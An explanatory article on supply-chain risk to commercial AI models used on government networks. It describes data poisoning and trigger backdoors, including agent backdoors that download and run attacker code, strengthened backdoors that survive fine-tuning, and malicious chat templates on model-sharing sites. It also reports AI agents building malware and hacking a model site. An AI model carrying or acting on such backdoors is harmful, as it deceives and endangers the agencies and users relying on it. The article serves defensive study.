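# Supply-chain risk in fine-tuning commercial AI models for secure government networks

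## Commercial AI models on classified and restricted networks

The supply-chain risk of an AI model is the chance that it reaches its user already compromised, because someone tampered with its training data or with the finished model during delivery. Governments have taken on more of this risk as they have begun to run commercial models on classified networks. An agency can control who enters its buildings, who logs in to its machines and what crosses its network boundary, and still load a model that a company trained elsewhere on data the agency has never seen. Neither these controls nor disconnecting the network from the internet can undo tampering that happened during training. The section on limiting harm covers the risks that remain on an isolated network.

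Most of the public record concerns the US Department of Defense, which President Trump rebranded the Department of War by executive order in 2025.

### How a model is made, and how it can go wrong

A language model is a very large calculation. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training. When a company delivers a model, the delivery is mostly a file of these numbers.

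Training usually runs in three stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. At each position, the training software computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, which is large when p is small. The result is a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other organisations can adapt, though at this point it is better at continuing a text than at answering a question. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same method on a much smaller set of requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which are scored by a person, another model or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs), and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

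All three stages change the same weights. Each training example adjusts them slightly, and the changes are not labeled by source, so someone who has only the finished weights cannot directly read which documents were used in training or what effect any one document had.

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. In a hypothetical case, a coastguard office uses a model to label port inspection reports "routine" or "inspect", and a smuggling ring wants reports on its cargo labelled "routine". Long before the office bought the model, the ring posted several hundred fake reports online. Each contained the phrase "amended berth note" and was labelled "routine", however alarming its contents. The developer's software collected these reports along with other training data. The resulting model sorts ordinary reports well, but it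 labels any report that contains the phrase as "routine". This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger.

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. A tester here could add the phrase to 200 reports that plainly deserve an inspection and count how many the model now calls routine. If it calls 190 routine, the attack success rate is 95%. The tester should also run the same reports without the phrase. If the model still calls 6 of them routine, that 3% is ordinary error and the phrase accounts for the rest. This test requires knowing the phrase, which the coastguard office does not know. The office tries the model on 1,000 past reports, none of which contains the phrase, finds that it sorts 96% of them correctly, and has no reason to suspect a problem.

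Poisoning can also do harm without a trigger, for instance by making the model slightly too lenient about one shipping line in every report. Ordinary testing is more likely to catch this than poisoning that depends on a trigger, if testers compare how the model treats different shipping lines.

### Three ways a model reaches an agency

| Form of delivery | Who holds the weights | Who can change them |
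|---|---|---|
| Service in a government-approved cloud | The developer, or a cloud company hosting for it | The developer, whenever it updates the service |
| Closed weights installed on a government network | The government or its contractor, on machines the developer does not run | The developer prepares new versions; the government decides whether to install them |
| Downloaded open weights | The agency, along with anyone else who downloads them | The agency, for its own copy; before that, whoever published or republished the file |

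With a hosted service, the model stays on the provider's machines. The coastguard office sends its reports there and gets labels back. The provider can replace the weights overnight, so the office's test results from March may not hold for the model it uses in April.

OpenAI has extended a version of this arrangement to classified work. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company keeps full discretion over its safety measures, runs and updates the classifiers that help enforce its limits on use, and has security-cleared engineers working alongside the government. The document does not specify where the weights are stored or who approves new versions, though on a classified network those details determine how much the deployment differs from an installed model.

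Anthropic's Claude is the best-known commercial model installed on these networks. In November 2024, according to the trade publication R&D World, Anthropic partnered with the data-analysis contractor Palantir and with Amazon Web Services to bring Claude into secure government environments. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over terms of use, the amount of control a developer keeps over an installed model's weights became a legal question in 2026. Government lawyers argued that the company could in theory update Claude in a way that endangers national security, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

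Anthropic told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon deploys a model, the company can neither see what it is doing nor shut it down, and that the Pentagon can test models first, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). An earlier declaration, described in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), said that company staff cannot log in to a military system to modify a running model and that updates need the government's approval. These are a litigant's statements about its own product, but they fit the way installed software normally works. Both sides were arguing about changes after delivery. If the smugglers' fake reports were already in the training data, a developer with no access to the deployed model would still have unknowingly delivered the backdoor.

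Open weights are the newest of these routes at the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) quotes an interview in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described the department's work with open-source suppliers as a new effort. An agency that downloads a model can examine the weights as closely as it likes, retrain them, and freeze them so that only its own staff can change them. It usually cannot see the training data, because developers of open-weight models seldom publish it. It also has to verify that the file it downloaded is the developer's original, since anyone can alter a copy and upload it under a similar name.

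### What the Pentagon was running by late 2026

Unclassified work goes through GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government as its first model. Approved versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified information. By then the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, 2026).

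It is less clear how much those users can do with it. In the spring, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported that they had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. But in September, one official interviewed for Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) complained of being unable to build agents there at all, or to connect the platform to other software.

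In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Prototypes from those contracts became the basis of the tools now on classified networks, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which drew on more than 400 pages of contract documents. For a while Claude was the only model from the original GenAI.mil partners in classified use. OpenAI signed its own classified agreement on 27 February 2026. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified data.

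An agreement does not mean that a company has a model in service. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight companies were already authorised to deploy and which were still seeking authorisation. Michael also counted Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, so some of the eight will mainly host models that others have trained. This matters when tracing a compromise, because a single model may pass through a developer, a cloud company and an integrator like Palantir before an analyst uses it.

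Michael told reporters that by September about 90% of the military's classified systems had moved off Anthropic's models. That included all work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting software. He expected the rest to move that month. He thought the Pentagon's mistake had been relying on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading developer changes so often.

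His reasoning concerns performance and bargaining power. The effect of using several suppliers on supply-chain security is harder to judge. Each supplier adds a training process that nobody at the Pentagon watched, but a backdoor in one developer's model will probably be missing from another's, unless both companies collected the same poisoned pages. If the coastguard office ran every report through two models, somebody would check any report that one labelled "routine" and the other "inspect". Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that people with access to several models can compare their answers. An agency gets that benefit only if it runs the same input through more than one model, rather than sending each task to whichever is fastest.

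### Tailored products and retrained models

Companies describe nearly all of these products as custom or tailored, but they use those words for very different things. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced "a custom ChatGPT". At its launch, Pentagon officials listed chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (saved instructions and documents that steer the model towards one task), none of which alters the model's weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the product also keeps users' data inside its own environment and out of training. All of this is consistent with an ordinary commercial model in a separate, more tightly controlled setting. Claude Gov, which Anthropic introduced in June 2025 as a suite of models for classified applications, sounds more like the product of further training, but the word "tailored" alone does not establish that.

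OpenAI's contract papers contain a stronger hint of retraining. A document that The Intercept obtained for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's deliverables. It defines Mission Models as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". Whether a model refuses a request depends largely on its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that seldom refused would probably need more of both. Looser filters and different standing instructions could also reduce refusals.

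OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the refusal wording is in the signed contract. OpenAI calls the document an early draft whose language it rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that it was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. The February contract for classified networks has the same heading about refining mission models, but the government redacted all the text under it. Some refinement therefore seems likely, but its extent is not public. OpenAI said in February that it was not supplying models without safety training.

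If the coastguard office's supplier has only put a new interface on the commercial model, the office inherits whatever that model learned, but so do millions of other users, who may find a problem first. If someone has retrained the model for a few government customers, the new training data could also introduce a problem, as could anyone able to write to the weights during retraining, and far fewer outsiders will use the result. This holds whether the retraining changes all the weights or only attaches an adapter, a small set of added weights that modifies the model's behaviour. The Pentagon also plans to train models on classified data, which the section on running the fine-tuning securely covers.

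### What accreditation covers

The Impact Levels grade cloud hosting environments and the data they may hold. An assessor accrediting an environment checks how it encrypts data, who has administrator rights, how quickly the operator patches software, what the logs record and how well the system separates customers' data.

None of these questions covers what the weights have learned. Two copies of the coastguard model, one trained with the fake reports and one without, would both pass. The files have the same size and format, the same software loads them, and neither tries to open a network connection or read a document it should not. When the phrase appears and the compromised copy answers "routine", the server is still working as the assessor approved, because it has only taken text from an authorised user, multiplied numbers and returned a word. In ordinary software, an assessor could at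 least search for the line of code that checks for the phrase. A model has no such line, because the association is spread across a great many weights, most of which are also used for legitimate tasks.

Accreditation gives the model some protection, but only after its weights arrive on the network. Limits on who can write to a server make it harder to alter or replace the weights there, and good logs help investigators after an incident.

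The Pentagon also does some testing of the models themselves. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it was approved for unclassified work. But "security testing" can range from probing a web interface to searching a model for triggers, so users can't infer from approval alone that anyone looked for a backdoor.

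Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would give the Pentagon more information about what happens before delivery. Companies with Pentagon AI contracts of $100 million or more would have to report who has access to their weights and training, and any sabotage of their data or models or unauthorised access to them. The Pentagon would then learn of tampering that a developer had noticed or suspected, but not of the smugglers' fake reports, which the developer's software collected routinely along with the rest of the web.

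## How a model can be compromised before delivery

An attacker can compromise a model through its training data, the people and software that train it, or the finished model file. The table follows the order in which a developer builds and ships a model.

| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | Traces the attack may leave | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | The ability to put text on pages that developers collect | The text itself, if the developer kept its training data; edit histories and domain records | Experiments |
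| Bought or contracted data | A job or account with a data supplier | The examples, and records of who submitted them | Experiments |
| Data generated by another model | Control of that model or of its output | Perhaps nothing readable in the text; records of which model wrote it | Experiments |
| A provider's employee | An ordinary staff login | Access logs, unless the employee can edit them | One alleged case of sabotage |
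| Training software | The ability to change the developer's code, or a package it relies on | Code history | The same alleged case |
| Stored weights | Permission to write to the storage | A file that no longer matches its recorded fingerprint | The same alleged case |
| Repackaging on a download site | A free account | The altered file, which anyone can inspect | Several documented incidents |

### Getting text into the training data

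Most early research on poisoning assumed that the bad data was already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could put it there. Large image datasets often circulated as lists of links with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures separately. If a web domain on the list expired, anyone who bought it could change what later users downloaded from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. The researchers simulated an attack on their own machines by replacing 1,000 of about 400 million images, and 60% of their attempts to make a model misidentify a chosen picture succeeded.

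An attacker can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders work from snapshots that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently, even if a volunteer reverts the live page moments later.

Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs of the expired-domain attack and found none. After they warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six adopted integrity checks based on hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the content changes. Three large datasets published later still had no hashes. Hash checks only detect changes made after the dataset builder first saw a page, so the smugglers' port reports would pass because they were false from the day they went online.

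Open datasets for language models now come mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and newer research examines which text from live pages ends up in training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections and found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 archived pages. They then swapped planted text into saved copies of those pages and ran the tools that prepare Dolma 3, an open training dataset. About 72% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplied together, these rates suggest that planted comments would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013).

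That is a low rate, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, most of which would not accept comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Adverts did not work, because the crawler saves the page before the advert loads. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate does not account for spam controls. A commercial developer's filters may also be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

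### How much poison it takes

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

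The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other half used only the two smaller sizes, with either half or double that ratio. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset, each pairing a keyword with random text. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the keyword appeared, then produce gibberish.

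The researchers measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p penalty, which rises as text becomes less predictable. At a rise of 50, the text was already visibly broken. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. Under the standard recipe, the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models, but this did not protect them.

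The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens in the largest run, and 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model on the standard recipe. The share may have mattered so little because clean text almost never contains the keyword, so adding more clean text does not teach the model a different response to it. This would apply less to a trigger like "amended berth note" if honest port reports also used the phrase.

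The team also continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model with a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number the model had seen mattered far more than the share.

There are good reasons not to apply the 250-document figure to a model on a government network. The backdoor in that study makes the model produce gibberish, which an analyst would notice immediately, so it could disrupt work but could not quietly mislabel a cargo. Anthropic's summary of the study says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They also put their documents straight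 into the training set, bypassing any filter. Some developers have another model rewrite web pages before training, and Graf and colleagues found that this step removes gibberish-style poison but lets through about two-thirds of false claims in ordinary prose.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that a real attacker might want. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them further into agents that type commands on a computer. The simulated attacker could only add documents to the pretraining data. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's web address and starts it. The attacker could change that program at any time, even after the model had shipped.

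One trigger was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths occur naturally on Anthropic's own machines, so the company would supply the trigger without knowing it. An agency's name in a folder path could presumably work the same way.

Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With the rare string, it succeeded on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. An 8% chance per try would be enough to reach the 92.7% figure, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. That might be enough for an attacker, because an agent that works in the same folders every day gives the backdoor many chances to work.

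The wording of the poison made a large difference. Documents that stated the rule as a plain fact, in the style of a changelog or a forum answer, produced the 92.7%. Mock conversations that acted out the behaviour produced 3.2% in the same model, although they look more like the situation the agent eventually faces. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out, since a changelog entry looks much less suspicious than a staged conversation. Tests of general ability did not reveal the poisoning either, as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

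The attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, however, which was 0.1% of the training data and 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. An attacker relying on comments alone would have to try nearly 400 million pages at the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run, compared with none when the trigger was absent. A run with 50,000 documents scored 0.8%, so differences this small are mostly noise. Hu and colleagues did not test the smaller doses with the file-path trigger, which had been about nine times as effective in the largest model. Nobody has yet published the smallest number of documents needed for a reliable agent backdoor.

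The other gap is that both teams tested models much smaller than frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with every increase in size they tested, but their largest model had only 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues saw the reverse in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They planted a preference for one brand over another, and less of it survived later training in the larger models. The next section discusses this disagreement. Both teams also planted only simple behaviours. A coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits would be more dangerous than one that repeats a fixed command, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned web pages could produce such an agent.

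### Bought and contracted data

Developers buy much of the data for the later stages of training, such as example answers and ratings, from outside contractors. This data is an attractive target because the datasets are smaller than those used in earlier training and shape the model's behaviour more directly.

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on this stage, using a backdoor more useful to an attacker than one that produces gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The Llama model kept refusing when they used a similar but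 incorrect trigger, and its scores on ordinary tests barely changed.

Larger models do not seem to be safer from poisoned data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors, cites a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from such data more quickly. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers vet data from their own staff and suppliers less carefully than web data, because they expect outsiders to tamper with the web and may underestimate the threat from people they work with.

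Souly and colleagues acknowledge that how easily someone could get poisoned examples through a real contractor is less well studied. Some attacks don't require a job with the developer or a contractor. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a developer trains on user feedback, users can prompt the model to give bad answers and then rate them highly.

Poisoning the fine-tuning data often leaves readable evidence, because the trigger may be in the examples and a contractor usually knows who submitted what. The poisoned examples can be hard to find, though. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 clean ones, and most of the filter set-ups they tried failed to catch any of the 100.

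### Data generated by another model

Developers increasingly train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. An attacker who controls the teacher, or can edit its output, may be able to influence the student.

Text written by one AI model can pass on a preference to models trained on it, sometimes without any hint in the text itself. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases increased student models' preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned the effect into a deliberate attack. The attack survived 11 data-level defences, including having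 another model rewrite every example, and could plant behaviour that only a password triggered.

How widely subliminal learning applies is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* attributes it to LoRA, a common kind of adapter. If that is right, the effect matters most to whoever fine-tunes with adapters, which could be the agency itself. But earlier researchers also saw the effect in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish that service's fine-tuning method.

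A teacher model's existing backdoor passes to a student less easily by accident. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation (2026)*, a backdoor that made the teacher refuse requests transferred weakly or not at all when the student trained on the teacher's text, probably because the trigger rarely came up and the text contained few of those refusals. The backdoor could transfer substantially when the student learned from the teacher's full output probabilities, which carry more information than the single token the teacher writes at each step. It would therefore help the coastguard office to know which model generated a supplier's training data and whether the supplier trained on that model's text or its probabilities.

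### Employees, training software and stored weights

In the best-documented insider case, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for disrupting its model training (Rogelberg, 2024). ByteDance later sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with code in June and July out of anger over how the team allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). The company disputes the scale of the damage claimed in social media posts and says that its commercial projects and large models were unaffected.

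The alleged methods cover three of the points of entry in the table. People Matters, citing media accounts of an internal investigation, lists random delays in training runs, reversed training steps and changes to colleagues' weights. The intern also reportedly attended colleagues' troubleshooting meetings and used what came up there to refine the sabotage. The intern allegedly also put a backdoor in saved models through an unsafe file format. "Backdoor" here appears to mean hidden code that gives someone access to a machine, rather than a behaviour the model has learned.

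ByteDance investigated because its training runs kept failing. Someone planting a backdoor would want training to go smoothly, so there would probably be no such failures to prompt an investigation. Banerjee and Aarne also warn about senior executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

Outside software increases the number of people who could interfere with a model. When Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains to see who was still downloading image datasets, 77% of the traffic carried the signature of a single open-source download tool. A malicious change to a tool that popular could affect many developers at once. Software can also bypass safeguards. Two of the older datasets came with hashes, but nearly all of the third-party programs for downloading them ignored the hashes.

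Crude tampering with finished weights is fairly easy to spot. Setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise makes the model perform suddenly worse than its saved training records show. Banerjee and Aarne are more worried about an attacker training a poisoned version elsewhere and swapping it for the real file. The replacement can perform normally. A hash recorded beforehand would expose the swap, unless the attacker could also change the record. It would not expose poisoned training data, because the model would already have been poisoned when the developer recorded its hash.

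### Repackaged downloads

Most confirmed incidents involve public download sites, and the harmful content has usually been in the files that accompany the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site. The scan found five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads. All five used GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer.

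The attackers used the chat template, a small program that comes with a model and assembles the text the model reads before each reply. In one campaign, a phrase in the user's message made the template add a hidden instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. To the user, this would look just like a triggered backdoor learned in training, although the weights were clean. In the other campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of the model file, in a section which model-loading software never reads. The template then made the model offer users a command that would unpack the program.

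That attacker uploaded the files first and altered the templates days later, so an agency that approved the first version and then downloaded the model again would have received the altered templates. An isolated network would have prevented the script in the first campaign from downloading. The hidden Windows program would have arrived inside the model file, but it would have needed a connection to reach its operator.

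Other fakes are simpler. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a wave of counterfeit copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machine. One of the most popular contained no model. In November, the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that an AI agent had built the fake, and that the malware ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after upload. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

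The sites themselves are targets too. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026. An intruder with enough control over such a site could replace a model under its developer's real name, so checking the account name would not help.

Düzgün scanned 3.27 million repositories for tampered files and found five bad ones. The scan would not have caught a model that had learned a backdoor from poisoned data.

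### Claims about frontier models

No one has publicly confirmed a case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a frontier model. This is only weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because ordinary use would seldom reveal a well-made one and a developer that found one might not announce it.

The closest claim concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Banerjee and Aarne present it as a real attack, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safety limits. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) is their source, so the claim depends on the account of the person who says they carried out the attack.

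A similar claim from the same researcher suggests another explanation. The Stack reported that Pliny had bypassed the limits of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with text planted online months earlier. Pliny said the model found the text with its search tool. Such an attack needs no poisoned training data, because the model reads the planted page during the conversation. Since R1's weights are public, anyone can run the model without a search tool to check whether the trick still works. On a classified network, a model that cannot search the web could not retrieve the planted page, but it would still have anything it learned in training.

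## Whether fine-tuning removes an inherited backdoor

When an agency fine-tunes a commercial model on its own clean data, the training often weakens an inherited backdoor but does not reliably remove it. An attacker who expects the fine-tuning can prepare the model to withstand it. Later experiments showed these limits after some researchers had been more optimistic. Sha and colleagues, for example, titled a 2022 paper *Fine-tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*.

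### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Suppose the coastguard office fine-tunes its compromised model on 5,000 correctly labelled old port reports, none of which contains the trigger phrase "amended berth note". The training corrects the model's ordinary mistakes on those reports. But without the trigger, the model never gives the smugglers' answer during training, so no example penalises that answer. The backdoor may still weaken as a side effect, because fine-tuning changes weights that the backdoor also uses.

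If the office knew the trigger phrase, it could correct the behaviour by adding the phrase to alarming reports and training the model to label them "inspect". *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes its own removal method and compares it with two fine-tuning defences. One fine-tunes the model on ordinary instructions, and the other uses the same instructions with the trigger inserted into each. An agency that doesn't know the trigger can use only the first.

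Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe the side effect with a short formula. Their backdoor loss is the usual −log p penalty, with p now the probability of the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present, so a strong backdoor has a low loss. A gradient lists, for every weight, how fast a loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A clean training step of size η subtracts η times the clean gradient from the weights, which lowers the loss on the clean data. To a first approximation, the same step changes the backdoor loss by:

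−η × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients' entries for each weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the clean step also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the step leaves the backdoor roughly as it was.

A model with only two weights might have a backdoor gradient of (2, −1) and a clean gradient of (−1, 1). The dot product is (2 × −1) + (−1 × 1) = −3, so with η = 0.01, one clean step raises the backdoor loss by 0.03. If the attacker's output had a probability of 90% before the step, it would have a probability of about 87% after it. In practice both gradients change after every step, so the formula cannot predict the effect of thousands of steps.

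The formula suggests that a backdoor's survival depends on its initial strength and on whether clean training pushes against it. Zhan and colleagues tested this on variants of one backdoored model. Among variants that clean training pushed against about equally, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, survival generally rose with the dot product, though not at every step.

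### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In the main experiment, an attacker supplies a coding model and an unsuspecting developer turns it into an agent that fixes software bugs. The trigger is a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE", which is meant to make the agent upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server.

Zhan and colleagues used three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The simulated developer fine-tuned each one for 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean records of successful bug fixes, or nearly five passes through the data. It then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other coding tasks, rewarding the model for fixing the bug or for writing a patch close to the correct one. The attacker's data and the developer's came from different tasks. The researchers measured attack success by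 giving each model 100 triggered inputs, letting it respond once to each and counting the upload commands.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Nearly all of the change in attack success happened during fine-tuning. The changes during reinforcement learning were one input out of 100 each, which is consistent with no effect. In a second test, which put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the 30B model's attack success rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This could also be chance, and Zhan and colleagues do not settle on a cause. None of the models issued the command on 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

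The last column gives results for a backdoor that the attacker strengthened before release. The attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do and which agent software it would use, but had not seen the developer's training data. On the 7B model, the strengthened backdoor still had a 76% success rate after both stages of training, compared with 20% for the ordinary backdoor. Both versions of the model then solved 9% of a standard set of software tasks, so a developer comparing their performance would have had no reason to prefer either one.

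These results also show the limits of the formula. The ordinary backdoors all started with a negative dot product, which is consistent with how much they weakened. The strengthened backdoors started with a slightly positive one, so according to the formula, clean training should at first have reinforced them. The 30B model started with the highest strength and dot product, yet it kept far less of its backdoor than the 7B model.

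Other researchers have also worked on making backdoors last. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tests such backdoors against successive rounds of clean training, first on the task used to plant the backdoor and then on programming and mathematics. Zhan and colleagues adapted the paper's attack to their 7B coding agent. After fine-tuning, it still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor in the same set of runs.

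More clean training helped, but it mattered which data the developer used. Another 3,100 updates on the original records only reduced the 7B model's attack success from 20% to 17%, and 800 more left it at 16%. Starting from the 17% model, 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records reduced the rate to 2%. Novelty may not fully explain this drop, because the new records were of failed bug fixes and the run was much longer than the 800-update run it was compared with. Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the model was still as good at its job afterwards. Still, an agency with more clean data would probably do better to use it than to repeat the old data.

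### How far to trust these numbers

The 30B model provides the least convincing evidence of the three. It solved 33.7% of the 300 software tasks before the attacker modified it and 6.7% with the backdoor installed. An agency that ran the same test on delivery and compared the result with the developer's published score would notice a drop that large. Later training did not repair the damage. The model solved 5.3% of the tasks after fine-tuning and 4.7% after reinforcement learning. A model this poor would probably never reach an analyst, so its results provide little information about a more careful attacker.

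The clean 3B and 7B models solved none of the tasks to begin with, so we cannot tell from them whether planting the backdoor did similar damage. Planting a backdoor does not always do damage, since the models that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining did about as well as clean ones after the later training too.

The survival rates also depend heavily on details that an agency would not know. In an earlier version of the experiment, Zhan and colleagues divided the data differently, and a few of the records used to plant the backdoor also appeared elsewhere in the data. The training settings were the same, but attack success after fine-tuning was 40% on the 7B model and 49% on the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. Both experiments support the claim that some of the backdoor survives, but an agency could not use them to predict how much.

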